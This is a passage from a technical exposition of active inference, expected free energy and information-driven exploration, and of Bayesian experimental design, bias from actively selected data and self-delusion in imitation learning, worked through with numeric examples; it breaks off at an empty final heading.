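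| Score | Weak heater | Strong heater | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the target (matching) | 0.044 | 0.105 | Weak |
| Average surprisal under the target (maximising) | 0.545 | 0.105 | Strong |
| Expected free energy, if warmth is a fully observed state | 0.044 + 0 = 0.044 | 0.105 | Weak |
| Expected free energy, if warmth is noise around a known state | 0.044 + 0.500 = 0.545 | 0.105 | Strong |

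With the usual definition, active inference matches in one case and maximises in the other. Between these cases, the agent prefers the weak heater only while that heater's ambiguity is below 0.061 nats, the difference between the two divergences. This requires the state to explain at least 88% of the entropy of the weak heater's readings, so even moderate noise makes the agent prefer the strong heater.

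The claim that active inference seeks the most probable input is therefore too general. Hafner and colleagues derive it by writing expected free energy as the joint divergence plus the entropy of the inputs, the expression that Kenny obtained without approximations. With that expression, the agent chooses the strong heater in both cases. But Kenny notes that the active inference literature has not used this expression.

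They also limit the claim to a hypothetical agent that has learned everything it can, which they think unlikely in a complex environment. For such an agent, they are right about anything that stays fixed, such as the thermometer's reliability, because once the agent knows it, only noise remains. But if the room becomes warm or cold at random, the agent learns something from each new reading that it could not have learned before. The usual expected free energy then continues to match, however long the agent has been running.

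Active inference also differs from minimising the joint divergence in the order of its calculations. An active inference agent first uses expected free energy to calculate a prior over plans, then minimises variational free energy over its beliefs and actions. It can choose actions that will bring useful information, but it does not adjust its representation of the world to make better choices possible. An agent that minimises the joint divergence uses the same objective for its beliefs and actions, so its representations can change to support its actions.

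The remaining difference is the amount of computation. Typical implementations score every possible plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. Four possible actions at each of ten steps give 1,048,576 plans. According to Hafner and colleagues, this is why active inference was limited to simple tasks at the time. The objective itself does not require scoring every plan, and Champion and colleagues list methods that avoid it, such as tree searches that concentrate on promising plans.

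### The dark room

According to the dark-room objection, organisms that act to minimise surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Organisms don't do this, so the objection applies to any theory that explains behaviour by the avoidance of surprise. Hafner and colleagues likewise warn that minimising surprise can lead to trivial solutions.

The usual reply is that surprisal depends on the model, as in Parr and Friston. Suppose an agent's target gives "light" a probability of 0.9 and "dark" 0.1. In a permanently dark room, every reading is perfectly predictable but has a surprisal of 2.303 nats under the target. In a room that is light 80% of the time, the readings are less predictable but their average surprisal is 0.545 nats, so the agent should leave the dark room. The agent in the simulation by Buckley and colleagues moved for the same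 reason. It could predict the temperature where it started, but it preferred 4 degrees.

This answers the objection as it stands, but the explanation now depends entirely on the target, and any settled behaviour minimises the divergence from some target. We can explain an animal that leaves dark rooms by saying its target favours light, and one that lives in a cave by saying its target favours the dark. The theory predicts what an animal will do only if we can identify its target without first watching what it does.

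The reply also works only if the agent cannot revise its target too easily. Champion and colleagues mention agents that learn their preferences from experience. Suppose such an agent starts with counts of nine for "light" and one for "dark", and adds one to the matching count for each new input. Van Oostrum and colleagues update the probabilities in an agent's model this way. After 90 readings in the dark, the agent's preference for "dark" has risen from 0.1 to 0.91 and the surprisal of a dark reading has fallen from 2.303 to 0.094, so the agent now prefers the dark room.

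A harder version of the objection gives the agent a mild preference for the dark. Suppose the agent can move freely between four rooms, and the target gives a probability of 0.4 to the input from the dark room and 0.2 to the input from each of the others. If the agent always chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, it never leaves the dark room, which scores 0.916 against 1.609 for each of the others. Hafner and colleagues argue that matching the target avoids such narrow behavior, because the agent should visit inputs in proportion to their probability under the target. Here it would spend 40% of its time in the dark room and 20% in each of the others.

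An active inference agent does the same if it samples its plans as van Oostrum and colleagues describe. In this example, each room's expected free energy is minus the logarithm of its target probability, so raising e to minus that energy gives back 0.4 and 0.2. Whether the agent stays in the dark room therefore depends on how it selects plans, a detail that the debate about surprise tends to leave out.

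Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that matching reduces to minimising surprise when the inputs are deterministic or equally noisy whatever the agent does, as they are for an agent that follows fixed plans through the four rooms. In those cases, they rely on information gain to keep the agent from only minimising surprise. An agent that does not know what the other rooms contain has a reason to go and look, even if it would rather sit in the dark. That reason disappears once it has learned what is in them, unless the rooms keep changing.

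## Why an open future gives a reason to explore

The agent's one reason to leave the dark room was that it did not know what the other rooms contained. To weigh this reason against its preferences, it needs to know how much it can expect to learn by looking. The usual measure is information gain, which is the KL divergence of the agent's belief after an input from its belief before it, averaged over the inputs it might receive.

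In the earlier thermometer example, the room was warm with a probability of 0.9. A "cold" reading lowers that belief to 0.529, a change of 0.448 nats, while a "warm" reading raises it to 0.976, a change of only 0.0447. The agent expects "cold" 17% of the time, so before it looks at the thermometer the information gain is

0.17 × 0.448 + 0.83 × 0.0447 = 0.113 nats.

If the reading is "cold", the agent is less sure about the room than it was at the start. It then has more to learn from a second, independent reading, whose information gain is 0.276 nats.

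The value 0.448 also appeared in the table of free energies as the complexity of the Bayesian belief. It counted as a penalty there because the agent had to move that far from its prior to explain a reading it already had. Information gain is the same quantity averaged over readings that have not arrived. The dispute over exploration is largely about whether a planning agent should treat information gain as a penalty or a benefit.

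### Information gain in the joint divergence

As inputs arrive, an agent's belief moves from its prior to a belief based on past inputs, and from there to a posterior based on all of them. Hafner and colleagues split the information that the inputs carry about the latent variable z at the middle point:

information ≥ E[ln target(z | past) − ln belief(z)] + E[ln target(z | past, future) − ln belief(z | past)],

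where E is the average under the actual distribution. In the example, the first average covers the "cold" reading and the second covers the reading the agent could still take. The two sides are equal if the agent's inference is exact.

With this split, the past inputs contribute the familiar variational free energy to the joint divergence, apart from a constant. The future inputs contribute

E KL[actual(future | past, z) || target(future | past)] − E[ln target(z | past, future) − ln belief(z | past)].

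The KL term measures how far the future inputs are from the preferred ones for each value of the latent variable. The term after the minus sign is the information gain, so raising it lowers the divergence.

What the agent explores depends on what it is uncertain about. It might open a door to see what is behind it if z is a hidden state, or try different actions to learn the rules of its environment if z stands for the parameters of its model. For parameters, Hafner and colleagues show that the total information gain is at least the sum of the gains at each step. The agent can collect these step-by-step gains as an "intrinsic reward" alongside any task reward. They conclude that every latent representation should come with an information gain term, because the agent then has the same objective for past and future inputs.

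This term rewards information only if future inputs depend on the latent variable under the actual distribution. Hafner and colleagues leave out that dependence when they set up their example with unknown parameters, although it appears in their result. Without that dependence, no input could be evidence about the parameters, and the term could never be positive.

### Why fixed inputs give no guidance

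Suppose a reward lies in the left or right arm of a maze, with equal probability, and the agent can look at one of three signs before it chooses. The honest sign always shows the correct side. The random sign shows the result of a coin toss. The stuck sign always shows "left". Looking at the honest sign removes all the agent's uncertainty about the reward's location, which is an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Looking at either of the other signs gives an information gain of zero.

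An agent might instead assume that every sign will show "left" half the time, wherever the reward is. It then calculates an information gain of zero for all three signs and has no reason to choose the honest one. Its mistake is to use one forecast for every action, as the agent that assumed a warm room did when it saw no reason to turn on the heater.

A forecaster who gets a thermometer reading every hour can expect to learn from the next one. But the expected gain is the same whatever the forecaster does, so it gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. The same is true of information gained from past inputs, since no policy can change what the agent has already learned. Information gain gives an agent a reason to choose one policy over another only if the policy affects which inputs the agent will receive, or how much it will learn from them.

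### What a divergence rewards

Suppose the agent has no preference between seeing "left" and "right", so its target gives each a probability of 0.5. Once the agent knows where the reward is, the honest sign's reading is certain, which is 0.693 nats away from the even target. The reading also provides 0.693 nats of information gain, so with exact inference the future part of the joint divergence is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. The stuck sign scores 0.693 − 0 = 0.693, so the agent prefers the honest one. The random sign scores 0 − 0 = 0, the same as the honest sign, although it gives the agent no information.

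Millidge, Seth and Buckley explain where this comes from. A divergence from preferred inputs rewards the agent for keeping its future inputs varied, and

entropy of future inputs = information gain + ambiguity.

All the variety in the honest sign's readings is information, while all the variety in the random sign's readings is noise, or ambiguity. Hafner and colleagues write that maximising information gain steers an agent towards "diverse but predictable inputs". This is true of the information gain term, but the whole divergence here rewards both signs equally. To make the agent prefer the honest sign, a designer would have to write a target that gives the random sign's readings a lower probability.

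Evidence objectives, as Millidge, Seth and Buckley call them, maximise the probability of the inputs under the target. They have no term that rewards variety, so they give no reason for directed exploration. Millidge and colleagues place most reward-maximising methods in this group, including maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which explores only by making actions more random.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley also suggest that divergences could explain a puzzling human behaviour. When one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time, even though always choosing the better one would earn more. An agent that matches a target distribution does the same. The researchers accept that this is a poor strategy in a simple, unchanging task. They think the extra exploration could make up for the loss in a changing task, but they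 did not test this.

### Does exploration follow from free energy?

Supporters of active inference often present exploration as a natural result of minimising free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) point out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that Parr and Friston's argument for expected free energy needs a definition of the free energy of a future that depends on a plan. Researchers had taken expected free energy to be that definition, but Millidge and colleagues argue that it is not the natural one.

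They compare three objectives. Let x be a future input and z the latent state. For each plan, belief(z) is the agent's belief about z before it receives x, and belief(z | x) is its belief afterwards. The averages are over the inputs and states the agent predicts for the plan.

- Free energy of the future = E[ln belief(z | x) − ln target(x, z)]
- Expected free energy = E[ln belief(z) − ln target(x, z)]
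- Free energy of the expected future = E[ln prediction(x, z) − ln target(x, z)]

The free energy of the future averages the ordinary variational free energy over inputs that have not arrived. Kenny's literal version of expected free energy has the same form, and Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković had proposed an equivalent objective in 2018. Like variational free energy, it splits into an accuracy term and a complexity term. The complexity term is now the information gain, and it still increases the free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley write that an agent minimising this objective tries to get what it wants "while trying to explore as little as possible".

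Expected free energy differs only in its first term, which uses the belief before the input instead of the belief after it. Subtracting the information gain from the free energy of the future makes exactly this change:

E[ln belief(z | x) − ln target(x, z)] − E[ln belief(z | x) − ln belief(z)]

= E[ln belief(z) − ln target(x, z)].

The belief after the input cancels, and the result is expected free energy. The subtraction turns a penalty for information into a reward.

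The free energy of the expected future is the KL divergence of the predicted future from the desired one, so it is a joint divergence like that of Hafner and colleagues. It equals the free energy of the future minus the whole entropy of the predicted inputs, so it subtracts the ambiguity as well as the information gain.

The three signs show how the objectives differ. The scores below are in nats, where lower is better, and use the even target and exact inference.

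| Objective | Honest sign | Random sign | Stuck sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Only expected free energy favors the honest sign. The free energy of the future gives the agent no reason to look at it, but here gives no reason to avoid it either, because its perfect accuracy offsets the penalty. The penalty determines the choice if the designer states preferences over states instead of inputs and leaves the agent indifferent between those states. The stuck sign then scores 0 while the honest sign still scores 0.693, so the agent chooses the sign it cannot learn from.

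Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also relate both objectives to the average surprisal of the predicted inputs under the agent's preferences. The free energy of the future is never below this average, so minimising it lowers an upper bound on the average surprisal. Expected free energy is below the average whenever the information gain exceeds the error in the agent's inference. An agent can then reduce expected free energy by seeking information without making its inputs any less surprising, as the honest sign illustrates.

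In "Whence the Expected Free Energy?", Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley conclude that expected free energy contains an exploration term "by construction" and that minimising free energy into the future does not necessarily make an agent explore. They do not object to using expected free energy, but they encourage researchers to experiment with other objectives. They prefer the free energy of the expected future, which becomes ordinary variational free energy once an input has arrived, so one objective can serve both inference and planning.

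They expect agents that use it to explore in the same way as agents that use expected free energy, because the information gain terms are identical. But the random sign shows that the behaviour can differ. The cause, which they acknowledge, is an extra term that draws the agent to states where it is less certain what it will observe. In a noisy environment, a designer who swapped one objective for the other could end up with an agent that watches the noise.

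They considered one future step at a time, in discrete time, and thought a continuous-time theory might still provide a principled basis for exploration. They also expected that deriving the best way to explore would require linking several time steps and modelling how the agent learns.

Linking the steps is enough to give an agent a reason to look at the honest sign. If it can choose an arm after reading that sign, it will find the reward every time, compared with half the time after reading either of the other signs. It needs no separate bonus for gaining information, because the information helps it find the reward. The agent does have to predict what each sign will show and how it would respond to what it sees.

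### Exploration as a prior

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), recovers expected free energy from a single variational objective. They start with a model of the future and a preference distribution, then multiply these by three further factors, called epistemic priors. Each factor is the exponential of a quantity that the agent can calculate from its own beliefs:

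- One favours plans that keep many future states possible.
- One favours states whose inputs are predictable.
- One favours inputs that would change the agent's belief about an unknown parameter, such as the location of the reward.

With these factors in place, the variational free energy equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a complexity term and a constant. The agent can then find its plan by ordinary variational optimisation, without scoring every plan separately.

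The honest sign moves the belief about the reward by 0.693 nats, so the prior on informative inputs doubles its weight (e^0.693 = 2). The random sign has 0.693 nats of ambiguity, so the prior on predictable inputs halves its weight. The stuck sign keeps a weight of 1. In effect, the model assigns a higher prior probability to informative observations, and the agent acts to make them occur.

This answers one of Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley's complaints about expected free energy, that planning needed a different kind of objective from perception. But it does not show that exploration follows from minimising free energy, because the exploration is now built into the model's priors. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries say that they constructed these priors to produce expected free energy, and did not choose them as intuitive preferences. Unlike ordinary priors, which are fixed before inference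 begins, these also depend on the posterior that the agent is trying to find, so the agent has to search for beliefs that are consistent with the priors those beliefs imply.

A defender of active inference could reply that it puts all of an agent's preferences into its model, so a preference for information belongs there too. This is a reasonable way to design an agent, but it makes curiosity an assumption about the agent, like a preference for warmth, and a free-energy minimiser with other priors need not be curious.

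*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) rewrites the free energy with epistemic priors as the free energy of the original model plus separate entropy terms. This puts active inference in the same family as the types of planning inference that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result and shows that proper planning requires both the epistemic terms and the planning correction, the entropy term that stops an agent from assuming good luck. In three grid worlds, the full objective did better than versions without the epistemic terms or without the planning correction.

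### Three tests of the priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries compared three objectives in three environments. The simplest only conditions on the goal. The second adds the planning correction, and the third adds the epistemic priors instead.

| Result | Goal conditioning only | With planning correction | With epistemic priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze: success | 48% | 52% | 100% |
| T-maze: visits to the cue | 0% | 0% | 100% |
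| Reactivity Maze: success | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Reactivity Maze: visits to the cue | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey: success | 4% | 89% | 89% |

The T-maze tests whether an agent will make a detour for information in a deterministic environment. One of two arms holds a reward, and a cue below the junction shows which. The agent moves one location at a time, so it must plan several steps ahead to see the cue first. Over 200 episodes, the agents without the priors never visited the cue and did no better than guessing. This supports Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley's main point, since minimising free energy without an exploration term produced no exploration.

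The paper concludes that the priors are both necessary and sufficient for gathering information. They are necessary among the objectives tested, but an agent that planned to choose its arm based on what the cue showed could visit the cue for the reward alone. The maze results also don't establish which prior matters most. Readings away from the cue are random, so an agent that only disliked ambiguity would have some reason to visit the cue too.

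The priors were slow to affect the plan. The free energy seemed to settle after about 500 optimisation steps, but the agent needed about 1,500 to succeed every time. Over that period, the probability that its first move was towards the cue rose from about 0.05 to 0.41. In a smaller test with 1,500 steps, only one of the learning rates tried gave perfect success. If a designer had stopped when the free energy looked flat, the agent would have learned to pursue the reward but would not yet have learned to look for it.

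The Reactivity Maze builds on the dial problem from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues and adds chance. At the dial's highest setting, every move works as intended, but the right move depends on where the agent is. At lower settings, a move may drop the agent into a safe place that it cannot leave. With the dial at its highest setting, the reward is 1 for finishing at the correct goal and −1 for finishing at a wrong location. The safe place gives 0.33. Visiting a cue shows the agent which goal is correct, but carries a small penalty and sends the agent to a random location.

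The agent that only conditioned on the goal went to the safe place every time. With the planning correction, it took chances but still did not look at the cue. It reached the correct goal in 17% of episodes and averaged 0.18, which is worse than always going to the safe place.

This maze also shows that an agent can value information but fail to plan for using it. A standard active inference planner, which scores fixed sequences of actions, had done perfectly in the T-maze, but here it visited the cue in only 66% of episodes and succeeded in 61%. It still valued the information, but it could not take into account that it could adapt its later moves to the cue and its new location. Sophisticated inference, which models how the agent's own beliefs will change, visited the cue every time and succeeded in 94% of episodes. The agent with the priors inferred a policy that could respond to its location,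 and succeeded in all 200 episodes.

DoorKey is a larger environment with two rooms and a locked door. The agent sees only the three-by-three area around it and must find the key, open the door and reach the goal within 35 steps. The standard planner and sophisticated inference could not run at this size. The priors gave no advantage over the planning correction, and the agent that used them averaged 31 steps, compared with 27. The agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, so it has little need to go looking for information.

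In DoorKey, adding either the planning correction or the priors was enough. As the paper defines the objectives, the one with the priors does not contain the planning correction, and it did just as well. This contradicts the paper's interpretation of the 4% for goal conditioning as evidence that the correction is necessary.

### Learning the model itself

In the T-maze, the agent knows how the maze works and is uncertain only about which arm holds the reward. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) extends the method to agents that also have to learn what their observations mean or what their actions do.

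Such an agent can keep a count of how often each outcome has occurred. Suppose a sign can read "left" or "right" and the agent starts with a count of one for each, which makes every probability of "left" equally likely. Its next look at the sign gives 0.193 nats of information about that probability. After nine readings of each kind, another look gives only 0.024 nats. An agent that seeks information gain therefore goes to unfamiliar places first, and information gain affects its choices less as it learns.

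However, the standard approximation for updating these counts treats the agent's belief about the parameters as independent of the inputs it imagines while planning. Imagined inputs therefore cannot change the belief, so the information gain is zero for every plan. The agent can still learn from inputs it happens to receive, but it has no reason to seek out informative ones.

Waldeck's solution gives each step of the plan its own copy of the agent's current belief about the parameters. An imagined input updates only the copy for its own step, which is enough to show how much the agent would learn from it. However, an update to one copy does not change the others. If a plan visits the same place three times, the method counts the full gain each time, although the agent would learn less from the later visits. Replanning after every real step limits this error.

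In one experiment, agents had to learn what they would observe in each part of a maze. A four-step route to the goal led through fog, where an agent could lose track of its position. An eight-step route kept its position clear. The agent with the full objective reached the goal in 95.8 of 100 episodes on average, and in every one of the last 20. An agent with the planning correction but no information gain reached it in 81.4. More experience could not fix the problem because this agent's choice of route did not depend on what it learned about its observations.

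In this maze, information gain made the agent explore. When Waldeck removed it but kept the penalty for ambiguity, the agent never reached the goal and bumped into the wall beside its starting point in all 500 episodes. To an agent that has not learned what it will see, every unvisited place looks as ambiguous as possible, so the penalty kept it where it started.

Another maze tested whether an agent would learn what its actions do. It could gamble on a route that worked half the time or try a detour through doors it did not understand. The agent with the full objective took the detour and reached the goal in all 300 episodes, while the agent with only the planning correction gambled every time and succeeded in about 146. This maze gives weaker evidence for information gain, because removing the information-gain term alone changed nothing. Another part of the objective, which favours actions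 with uncertain results, also led the agent through the unfamiliar doors. With both removed, the agent gambled again.

Waldeck designed both mazes so that the agent could survive its mistakes and would run out of unfamiliar places fairly quickly. In a large environment, an agent that values information for its own sake could keep exploring long after it had learned enough to reach its goal.

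## Choosing data and learning from chosen data

A scientist who can take only ten measurements needs to choose each one carefully. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed running the experiment with the highest expected information gain, an approach that researchers now call Bayesian experimental design. David MacKay studied a similar idea for learning systems in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). Machine learning researchers use the term active learning for systems that choose which examples a person should label.

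### Choosing a measurement

The procedure is a loop:

1. List the possible measurements.
2. For each one, predict how likely each result is under each hypothesis.
3. Work out how far each result would move the belief, and average over the results.
4. Make the measurement with the highest average.
5. Update the belief on the real result and start again.

In Paninski's formal version of the repeated step, the experimenter chooses the next input to maximise the mutual information between the unknown parameter and the next input-output pair, given the posterior from all the data so far. The designer still has to decide what the information should be about, and MacKay derived a different selection rule from each of three answers.

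Suppose a hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false, and an agent can run one of two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result if the hypothesis is false | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a positive result if it is true | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Overall probability of a positive result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief in the hypothesis after a positive result | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected information gain, in nats | 0.193 | 0.020 |

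The agent should run test A. If the result is positive, a second run of A would add 0.126 nats on average and a run of B would add 0.013, so A is still the better choice.

Now suppose the agent treats the next reading as fixed. It forecasts a positive result with probability 0.5, whichever test it runs and whether or not the hypothesis is true. That forecast is correct on average for both tests, so checking the overall forecasts would not reveal a problem. But under this forecast both tests have zero information gain, like the three signs in the maze, so the agent has no reason to prefer A or to run any test that uses resources.

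An agent that compares the tests properly no longer assumes that its next input is fixed, but it still assumes that it knows how each test behaves. For example, it assumes that if it runs A, the result will be positive with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8. This is the forecaster's Bayesian assumption, applied to one measurement at a time. MacKay warned that all three of his rules depend on a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

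### When the model of a test is wrong

Suppose test A is broken and gives a positive result half the time, whatever the truth. The agent's model still gives A an expected information gain of 0.193 nats, and A scores higher than B whatever the agent believes, so the agent runs A every time. After ten runs, the positives and negatives are equal in number about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the agent is at least 94% sure of one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Ten runs of B would have favoured the right answer with probability 0.63 and the wrong one with probability 0.17.

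A passive learner with the same faulty model would also misread the results of A, but it might have received some results from B as well. The active agent sought out A because its model overestimated how much it could learn from A. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that active learning relies on the model twice, to choose the data and to learn from them.

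One of their test problems shows how much harm this can do even when every reading is accurate. The real relationship is a curve, y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², plus a little noise, for inputs between −4 and 4. The learner fits a straight line. If the relationship were a straight line, readings at the two ends would fix its slope and height best, so a learner that seeks information takes its readings there. Without noise, it would find y = −15 at x = −4 and y = 1 at x = 4, and draw the line y = 2x − 7. Over the whole range, that line has an average squared error of 34.1, compared with 5.7 for the best possible line, y = 2x − 1.67.

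Tang and colleagues split such errors into three parts:

total error = misspecification error + estimation error + 2 × (average product of the two deviations).

The misspecification error, 5.7 in this example, is how far the best available model is from the truth. The estimation error, 28.4, is how far the learned model is from the best available one. The product term, which is zero here, can raise or lower the total, depending on whether the two deviations tend to point the same way.

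The remedy multiplies the information gain of each candidate input by two other factors. The second factor is higher for inputs that make the collected data resemble the population the learner will face, and the third is higher for inputs where the learner's errors seem likely to offset the model's. In the straight-line problem, standard design did worse than choosing inputs at random, and the full remedy did best. But the product term is zero for every straight line when the best line is the one that minimises squared error over the whole range, so the third factor must have helped here by reducing the estimation error rather than by making errors cancel.

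In two more problems, locating signal sources and tracking a drug in the body, the full remedy again had the lowest error, although its data resembled the population least. Resemblance therefore does not fully explain the differences in error. A designer must choose some of the method's settings in advance, and some choices made it do worse than random selection in the drug problem.

### Trusting the data or the model less

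Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, looked at a different fault, in which some readings are corrupted. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of the reading. They replaced the likelihood with

exp(−ω × loss),

where the loss measures how badly the hypothesis fits the reading and ω, the learning rate, sets how much the data count. A suitable loss gives little weight to a reading that lies far from what the agent expected. They used the same loss to choose measurements, so readings that look like corruption also count for less when the agent plans.

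The table gives the distance between the agent's predictions and the real distribution, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (lower is better). In the drug problem, the agent made five measurements, each with a 50% chance of corruption in the harder condition. In the other problem, it made 30 measurements to locate two objects, with a 30% chance of corruption.

| Problem | Standard design and updating | Standard design, robust updating | Robust design and updating |
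|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, model correct | 0.111 | 0.372 | 0.348 |
| Drug, corrupted readings | 0.516 | 0.399 | 0.367 |
| Two objects, model correct | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Two objects, corrupted readings | 0.124 | 0.051 | 0.039 |

When readings are corrupted, robust updating alone produces about four fifths of the improvement, and choosing the measurements differently produces the rest. The robust method does worse when the agent doesn't need the protection. In the drug problem with a correct model, its discrepancy is three times that of the standard method.

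The result also depends on the measure. In the drug problem, the standard method had a lower root mean squared error than the robust method even with corrupted readings (1.92 compared with 3.03). Barlas and colleagues give more weight to the discrepancy because it captures differences in the shape of the distributions. The result also depends on the learning rate, ω, which the designer has to set before seeing any data. In a regression problem with corrupted readings, lowering ω from 1 to 0.4 raised the robust method's discrepancy from 0.480 to 0.906, compared with 0.548 for the standard method.

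In a fourth problem, the agent asked a person to compare baskets of goods to learn their preferences. When the answers were corrupted, robust updating had an error of 0.150 with robustly chosen questions, 0.155 with random questions and 0.189 with questions chosen by the standard rule. An agent with a doubtful model may therefore lose little by choosing questions at random, and it can do worse by relying on that model to choose them.

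Barlas and colleagues also tested the method of Tang and colleagues, which had coped with a model of the wrong shape. It gave no protection against corrupted readings in the drug problem, where its discrepancy was 1.35, more than twice that of standard design.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, don't specify the fault in advance. They treat design as a game in which the experimenter picks measurements and an opponent, "nature", then picks the worst data-generating process within a set KL divergence of the experimenter's model. The experimenter's best response is to update with

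posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as nature's allowance grows. At α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and as α approaches 0 the agent learns nothing from any measurement. The same analysis gives a cautious version of information gain, which penalises measurements whose benefit varies a lot from one result to the next.

They tested this on a trial that compares response rates in two groups, where the real counts varied more than the model allowed. With ordinary Bayesian updating, the error was 0.106 with the best allocation of subjects and 0.109 with a random one, so designing the trial barely reduced the error. With α = 0.115, the errors fell to 0.071 and 0.090 respectively. In a regression problem, the best α reduced the designed experiment's error only from 0.257 to 0.247.

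Abdulsamad and colleagues also found that the standard method reported larger information gains than the robust one but greatly understated its uncertainty. The agent calculates information gain with its own model, so a large gain shows that its belief changed a lot, not that it got closer to the truth. They add that guarding against the worst case can make designs too cautious, and that α reflects the experimenter's judgment of how far to trust the model.

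In the broken test example, this kind of caution makes the agent less confident but doesn't change which test it runs. With α = 0.5, the cautious gains are 0.105 nats for A and 0.010 for B, so the agent still runs A every time. Each positive result now doubles the odds instead of quadrupling them, so after six positives and four negatives, the agent is 80% sure of the hypothesis instead of 94%.

The agent will stop using the broken test only if it considers that the test might be broken. Suppose it initially gives that possibility a probability of 0.1. If half of the first twenty results are positive, the probability rises to 0.91, and test B becomes the more informative choice. This works only for faults that the designer thought to include.

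### Learning from data that the learner chose

Once the results are in, the agent has to decide whether it matters that it chose the measurements itself. Bayes' rule needs the probability of everything the agent observed under each hypothesis. For each step this is

P(choice | earlier data) × P(result | choice, hypothesis).

The agent chose the test from earlier data alone, so the first factor is the same under every hypothesis and cancels. A positive result therefore raises the belief to 0.8 whether the agent ran test A because it was the most informative, the cheapest or the nearest. Rubin uses the same reasoning to justify ignoring the process that causes missing data.

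The cancellation fails if whoever made the choice knew something that the agent doesn't. Suppose a colleague who knows the answer picks test A when the hypothesis is true and test B when it is false. The choice of test then reveals whether the hypothesis is true before any result arrives, and an agent that ignored the choice would miss its best evidence.

MacKay noticed that chosen data don't represent the population they come from, but dismissed the problem by appealing to the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on a parameter only through the likelihood. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) reply that the principle is controversial and that MacKay's use of it assumes a well-specified model. Tang and colleagues' experiments fit both positions. When the learner's model included the curve, all the selection methods had similar errors,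 however unrepresentative their data were. The choice of inputs made a lasting difference only when the learner had to fit a straight line.

Many learning systems minimise the average loss on their training examples instead of using Bayes' rule. That average estimates the population's average loss only if the examples are a fair sample. Suppose a collection holds 90 easy images with a loss of 0.1 each and 10 hard ones with a loss of 2 each. The true average is 0.29, but a learner that requests a hard image half the time will measure an average of 1.05.

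Farquhar and colleagues correct this by weighting each loss. For the first image, the weight is

1 / (number of images × probability of choosing this image).

Each easy image gets a weight of 1.8 and each hard one 0.2, so the expected weighted loss is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.29, which matches the true average loss. Later choices need a further adjustment because the learner can't pick the same image twice. The correction is exact only if every unlabelled image has some chance of being chosen. It couldn't fix the line through the two end points, for example, because the learner had no chance of choosing a point in the middle. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest adding some randomness to rules that always pick the top-scoring example.

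They tested the correction on a linear regression and on neural networks with about 80,000 parameters that classified images. The regression improved and came close to the fit it would have had with every label. For the networks, the correction removed the bias, but training with it gave similar or slightly worse results on new images.

Their explanation is that a flexible network has another bias, in the opposite direction. It fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Choosing hard examples makes the loss too high, and the two errors partly cancel. The regression had little overfitting to cancel. They recommend the correction for simple models and for measuring the performance of a finished model, where overfitting no longer matters. Of the 15 most-cited papers that followed up an influential study of active learning with images, they found that only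 two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

### Why an agent's own action is not evidence

In imitation learning, the expert plays the role of the colleague who knew the answer. A designer records an expert at work and trains a model to predict the expert's next action. The expert knew things that the records leave out, so each recorded action is evidence about those things. The designer then lets the model choose the actions. If the model still treats the actions in its history as the expert's, it will take its own guesses as evidence of what the expert knew.

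In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every opened box in the records contains a prize. A model trained on those records can't predict which box the expert will open. But once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly assigns probability 1 to the prize being there.

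The agent now has to choose without knowing where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of 0.5, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on that choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. It would have become equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct probability is still 0.5, because a random pick can't carry information about where somebody put the prize earlier.

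To avoid the mistake, the agent has to treat its own action as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues compare the two updates:

as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Here θ is the hidden fact, a is the action, o is what the agent observes afterwards, and "do" marks an action the agent set itself. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken this action. An agent that chose its action without knowing θ has to leave this factor out. In experimental design the corresponding factor cancels automatically, because the selection rule does not depend on the hypothesis.

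The agent can still learn from the effects of an intervention. When it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can infer from the second formula that the prize is in box 2. The agent also has to know the direction of causation. If a machine put the prize in whichever box the agent opened, the agent should be certain that opening box 1 would reveal the prize.

### Failures that look like successes

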